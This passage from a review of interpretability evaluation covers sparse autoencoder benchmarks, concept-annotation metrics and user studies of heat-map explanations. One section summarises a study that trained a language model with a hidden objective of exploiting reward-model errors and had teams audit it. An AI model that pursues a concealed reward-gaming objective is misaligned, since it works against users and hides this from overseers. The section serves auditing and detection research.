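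On many of the rest, each of the three starting points produced a different winner, so two researchers who each trained every variant once would probably have picked different best designs. The benchmarks' rankings also correlated less with each other when the designs were similar, with an average correlation of 0.08 for the four similar designs and 0.44 for the four different ones.

#### Checking against known features

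A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, arranged more realistically than in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. Some features can occur only when a broader one does, and some occur far more often than others. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE from true features.

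Sparse probing tracked the SAEs' true quality fairly well. On tasks that mixed features the SAEs had room to represent with features they did not, its scores had a rank correlation with true quality of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on how many SAE features the probe could use. But with 16 features, almost every SAE identified single concepts with over 99 per cent accuracy, so the scores barely distinguished SAEs whose true quality varied widely.

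TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting of 10 features (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 at 10 features but fell to −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at 10 features, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR. The evidence against both is good because separate tests revealed separate faults. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six, which he attributes to its larger number of tasks and more careful fitting of classifiers, but even sae-probes separated the Matryoshka variants poorly. He couldn't test interpretability or causal editing against known features because both need real language, so their scores may measure something other than quality even though they are repeatable.

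### Matching features to human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start with concepts that people have already marked in images, then look for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that match them. The images come from CUB, which contains bird photographs, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects. They use the SAEs to explain two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

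One concept may be split over several features, so the procedure lets a small group of features represent it together. It picks the feature that best fits the labels, sets aside the images that feature accounts for, and picks another for the remaining images. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. The procedure stops adding features when another no longer improves the F1 score.

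Suppose photographs 1 to 6 show birds with striped bellies and photograph 7 does not. Feature A is active on photographs 1 to 4, and feature B is active on 5, 6 and 7. Feature A alone has an F1 of 0.80. Together, the two features cover all six striped-belly photographs and one incorrect one, for an F1 of 0.92. The matching score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the average F1 over all the concepts.

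A feature might fit "striped belly" only because it responds to the kind of bush where such birds sit. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues had an image editor change one thing in a photograph and leave the rest alone, for example by turning a solid belly into a striped one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their second measure, called TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

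where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that was removed. If the "striped" features are active on 10 of 100 photographs before the edit and 70 after it, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.6. If the "solid" features go from 80 to 30, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.5, and the score is 1.1 out of a possible 2. For COCO, the edits only remove objects, so only the second term counts.

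One study compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. On CLIP, the matching score was clearly lower in both of the latter cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were worse at telling the cases apart. The first, which rates whether the images activating a feature resemble each other, hardly changed. The second, based on predicting concepts from features, separated the cases on COCO but not on CUB. The third, which measures whether images close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

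These results are better than those from the language benchmarks, but Klotz and colleagues set an easier test. Their baseline is an untrained SAE, whereas Korznikov and colleagues froze one part and trained the others. An SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder might also do well on both new measures, since they depend only on when features are active, but nobody has yet shown whether it would.

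The two measures don't always agree. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score mostly rose as the dictionary grew, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. With more features to choose from, the matching procedure finds more that fit the labels by chance. Even an untrained SAE's matching score rises with its size, and Klotz and colleagues subtract this untrained score when they compare dictionaries. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

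This approach also brings back the need for labels. A feature for something nobody annotated can't improve either score, however accurately it represents what the vision model has learned, and poor annotations make both scores unreliable.

### Claims about single features

All these results concern averages over many features, but people often want to make a claim about a single feature. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a grammar feature that led them to errors in a dataset's labels. Anyone can confirm those errors by reading the sentences, so the discovery doesn't depend on whether SAEs beat random baselines.

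A claim that a feature represents something the model has learned needs more support. An evaluator can measure the description's precision and recall on inputs not used to write it, edit inputs to see whether the feature's activation changes with the concept, and remove the feature to see whether the model's output changes. Repeating these tests on features from a partly random SAE would show how often a feature scores as well by chance.

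Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, with several random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each benchmark separately. Each of their SAEs took about twelve hours to train on a single GPU, so a new design and its baselines would take about two days, or six days with three seeds.

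## Whether explanations help people find faults and predict behaviour

People can use a LIME weight, a TCAV score and the description of an SAE feature for the same task, even though they can't be compared directly. An evaluator can give each group a different kind of explanation, ask everyone to find the fault in a model, and count how many people in each group succeed. These counts can be compared across methods, and a control group without explanations shows how many people would have succeeded anyway.

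Most published tests cover only part of this comparison. The main tests on image classifiers, from 2021 to 2023, compare heat maps with each other, with TCAV or with prototypes, but not with descriptions of neurons. Tests of SAEs are more recent and use language models.

To mark the answers, the evaluator has to know what the fault is. The usual solution is to plant one.

### A hospital tag in the training data

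Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a spurious cue that the user doesn't suspect. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group, then trained a network to sort X-rays into five age groups. In other versions the cue was vertical stripes or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

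To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the planted class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps with a standard measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

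| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heat maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also tend to highlight it when the network doesn't, so an engineer can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). With the blurred background, even the faulty network's maps barely resembled the ideal one, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays.

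The last row of the table simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only images without it. High similarity between the faulty network's maps and a normal network's maps would mean that the engineer couldn't detect the fault from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but by their own rule of thumb three of the four scores indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. This difference may still be useless in practice, because two normal networks might also produce different maps, and an engineer with one network has no normal network to compare it with.

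*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations from faulty and normal networks, so the same caution applies to using its result to advise engineers.

When a user already suspected the fault, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also ran it with only ordinary concepts, such as the regions of the hand that a radiologist inspects. The scores for the faulty and normal networks then did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, this is weak evidence that the scores were alike, but one would expect similar scores because TCAV tests each concept separately. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

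ACE could in principle propose the tag even if nobody suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only its segmentation step, which isolated the tag in 25 per cent of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. A rate of 25 per cent might be enough for the tag, because fifty tagged X-rays would supply about a dozen fragments of it, which could form a cluster.

A planted cue like this is probably easier to find than most real ones. The tag appears on every image of one class and nearly always determines the faulty network's prediction, whereas a real network may rely partly on several cues that overlap with legitimate evidence. But the test with untagged images is harder than much real work, because an engineer can often look at the training data, which contains the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, found the aeroplane padding by clustering heat maps of images that contained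 it.

### Would you deploy this model?

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad and TCAV, the researchers tested influence functions, which pick out the training images that most affected the model's answer. The table gives median ratings.

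| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know what to look for.

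SmoothGrad and TCAV helped a little. Without a warning, people who used them gave the faulty model a 3, one point lower than the group with no explanation, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people had become doubtful without rejecting the model. People who saw influential training images also gave the faulty model a 3, but they gave the normal model the same rating. Small differences in this table deserve some suspicion, because people who had a warning and no explanation preferred the faulty model to the normal one.

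### Birds with removable parts

Evaluators can also create images that let them check an explanation. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered pictures of cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To find out how much a network relies on the tail, an evaluator renders the same bird without one and measures how far the network's score for its species falls.

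Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of their training images, so the network was trained on birds with missing parts, such as tails, but not on photographs with grey patches. For the images with parts removed, they counted every species that fits the remaining parts as a right answer.

FunnyBirds scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method on three of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues list. It tested completeness by keeping or removing the bird parts that the explanation marked as important, and it penalised explanations that marked irrelevant parts. It tested correctness by comparing the explanation's ranking of the parts with their ranking by actual effect on the network's output. It tested contrastivity by checking whether an explanation for a different species highlighted the parts that the bird shares with that species.

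Hesse and colleagues compare different kinds of explanation by converting each into scores for the five parts. For a heat map, they add up the values of the pixels in each part.

Correctness was the weakest quality overall. The published score is a rank correlation $\rho$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relationship at all. Converting the scores back gives these average correlations between stated and actual importance:

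| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

RISE, like LIME, masks the image at random and records the network's response. On ResNet-50, none of the four methods gave much idea of which parts mattered more than others. The best method also changed with the network, so a ranking of methods on one network is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

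Some of the shortfall may come from how the test determines the correct answers. Removing one part at a time assumes that each part contributes separately, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing only one changes the output little, so a heat map that highlights both gets a lower score.

LIME's overall score, about 0.3 on every network, is misleading because it includes zeros for correctness and contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues enter these zeros because they treat a LIME explanation as a yes-or-no map of important patches, which leaves no importances to rank. But LIME does compute a weight for each patch, and an evaluator could have used these weights to score the parts. LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on completeness, close to Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues doubt that one number is enough to compare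 methods, and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

No people took part in these tests, so they measure only whether an explanation points to the right parts, but a reader might still misunderstand it.

### Predicting a classifier after fifteen examples

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do next. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to test six heat-map methods on 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

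In each of three short training sessions, participants saw five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heat maps. Testing without heat maps matters because participants could otherwise infer the answer from a map without learning how the model works.

The score divides the accuracy of people trained with an explanation by the accuracy of people trained without one:

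$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has seen $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has seen the same examples without the explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the three sessions.

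Colin and colleagues used three tasks, each with a different model. The first model told huskies from wolves by the background. The second classified leaves from two plant families that look alike to a layperson. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong on half the images, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without using the model. Bold marks scores significantly better than no explanation.

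| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, people trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84 per cent of the model's answers by the third session, compared with 63 per cent for people trained without explanations. A coarse map is probably enough to reveal that a model relies on snow. In the fox task, Grad-CAM had the lowest score, though no method's score differed significantly from that of people trained without explanations.

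Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is, such as which property of the ears matters. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which differ in other ways. It is also possible that the model's mistakes on foxes don't follow any rule a person could learn from fifteen pictures.

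There is little evidence that concept-based explanations do better, as they should if the problem is missing information about "what". Colin and colleagues cite a study on synthetic images in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the features a model used. Ramaswamy and colleagues found concepts barely more useful than example images.

Colin and colleagues found that better faithfulness scores didn't predict how useful explanations were to people. They measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, and some of the methods that did best on this metric were among the least useful. This is a reason to doubt the metric as a substitute for a user test, but it doesn't show that faithful explanations are less useful, because deletion metrics have faults too.

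### Spotting wrong answers

The people in that experiment were trying to learn how a model behaves, but a doctor or an inspector more often has to judge a single answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge single answers, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three models with built-in explanations. BagNet produces heat maps, while the other two match parts of a photograph to example patches from the training images.

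In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers removed the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4 per cent of the right answers and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent.

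Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. Participants clearly did trust wrong answers, but the study can't establish that explanations were the cause, because it had no group without them. Without class names, such a group would have had no basis for judging the answers. Some participants may accept most answers by default. However, Dembinsky and colleagues cite separate research in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining it.

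The distinction task showed four possible answers with an explanation for each, and participants had to pick the right one. Guessing would give 25 per cent. In a related task, participants tried to pick the answer that the model had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the right answer | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
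| Pick the model's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the model was wrong about a bird, participants identified the model's answer about half the time but found the right answer no more often than they would have by guessing. The second result isn't strong evidence against Grad-CAM, because an accurate explanation of a wrong prediction need not contain the right answer. Users do need a sign that something is wrong, and the agreement task suggests that Grad-CAM rarely gives a clear one.

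The participants still liked having explanations. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as self-driving cars.

Kim and colleagues note that most of their participants had little experience with machine learning and that the tasks were far from real use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the activation values that prototype models use to reach their answers. Neither of these two objections weakens the Grad-CAM results much, since participants in those tests chose among four options or accepted or rejected a prediction.

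With text classifiers, too, people can prefer explanations that they find less practical. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods, including LIME, SHAP and simple surrogates such as decision trees, using metrics and user studies. People found explanations of the whole model more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single predictions, but less practical. Explanations that score words were also more faithful than rule-based explanations. All nine methods work without access to a model's internals, so the comparison does not cover TCAV or explanations of neurons.

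### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

A fault planted in a language model can be much harder to describe than a hospital tag. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model tended to produce whatever it had learned reward models rate highly, even when this made an answer worse for the user.

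Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, didn't find the objective.

The four-team exercise is closer to real auditing than rating a dog classifier is, because the teams had to work out what to look for. It's weak evidence for SAEs in particular, because the three successful teams could also read the training data, which contained many clues. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of one tool from that of another tool or of the users' skill.

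### Whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful

Developers often choose between SAEs by their interpretability scores, assuming that a more interpretable SAE will also work better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this assumption for steering a model's text towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automatic score and steering with AxBench's score.

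They compared every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. It fell to −0.22 at about 520 and −0.05 at about 820, neither of which differs reliably from zero. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of equal sparsity and averaged the results, they got 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Sparsity may therefore account for part of the overall link, by affecting both scores. Noise probably weakens the link, because each steering score is based on only five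 test instructions per concept.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features can't steer at all, however readable they are. To find the ones that can, they amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j,$$

where the $p_j$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens. They kept features that changed this quantity a lot in either direction.

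They describe a low $C_k$ as a sign of confidence, but this isn't true in general. With $k=2$, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give a $C_k$ of 0.69, while a confident prediction with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 2.3. The mistake doesn't affect which features they chose, because they ranked the features by the absolute size of the change.

Choosing features this way improved steering by about 52 per cent on average over the best earlier method. Some of this gain may come from the procedure, which tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best. Among the chosen features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared or became slightly negative.

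This is a problem for anyone who uses interpretability scores to choose an SAE for steering, but SAEs have other uses. An auditor needs to recognise what a feature responds to, and may never amplify it. A readable feature that is active on passages about reward models could give an auditor a lead even if it were useless for steering.
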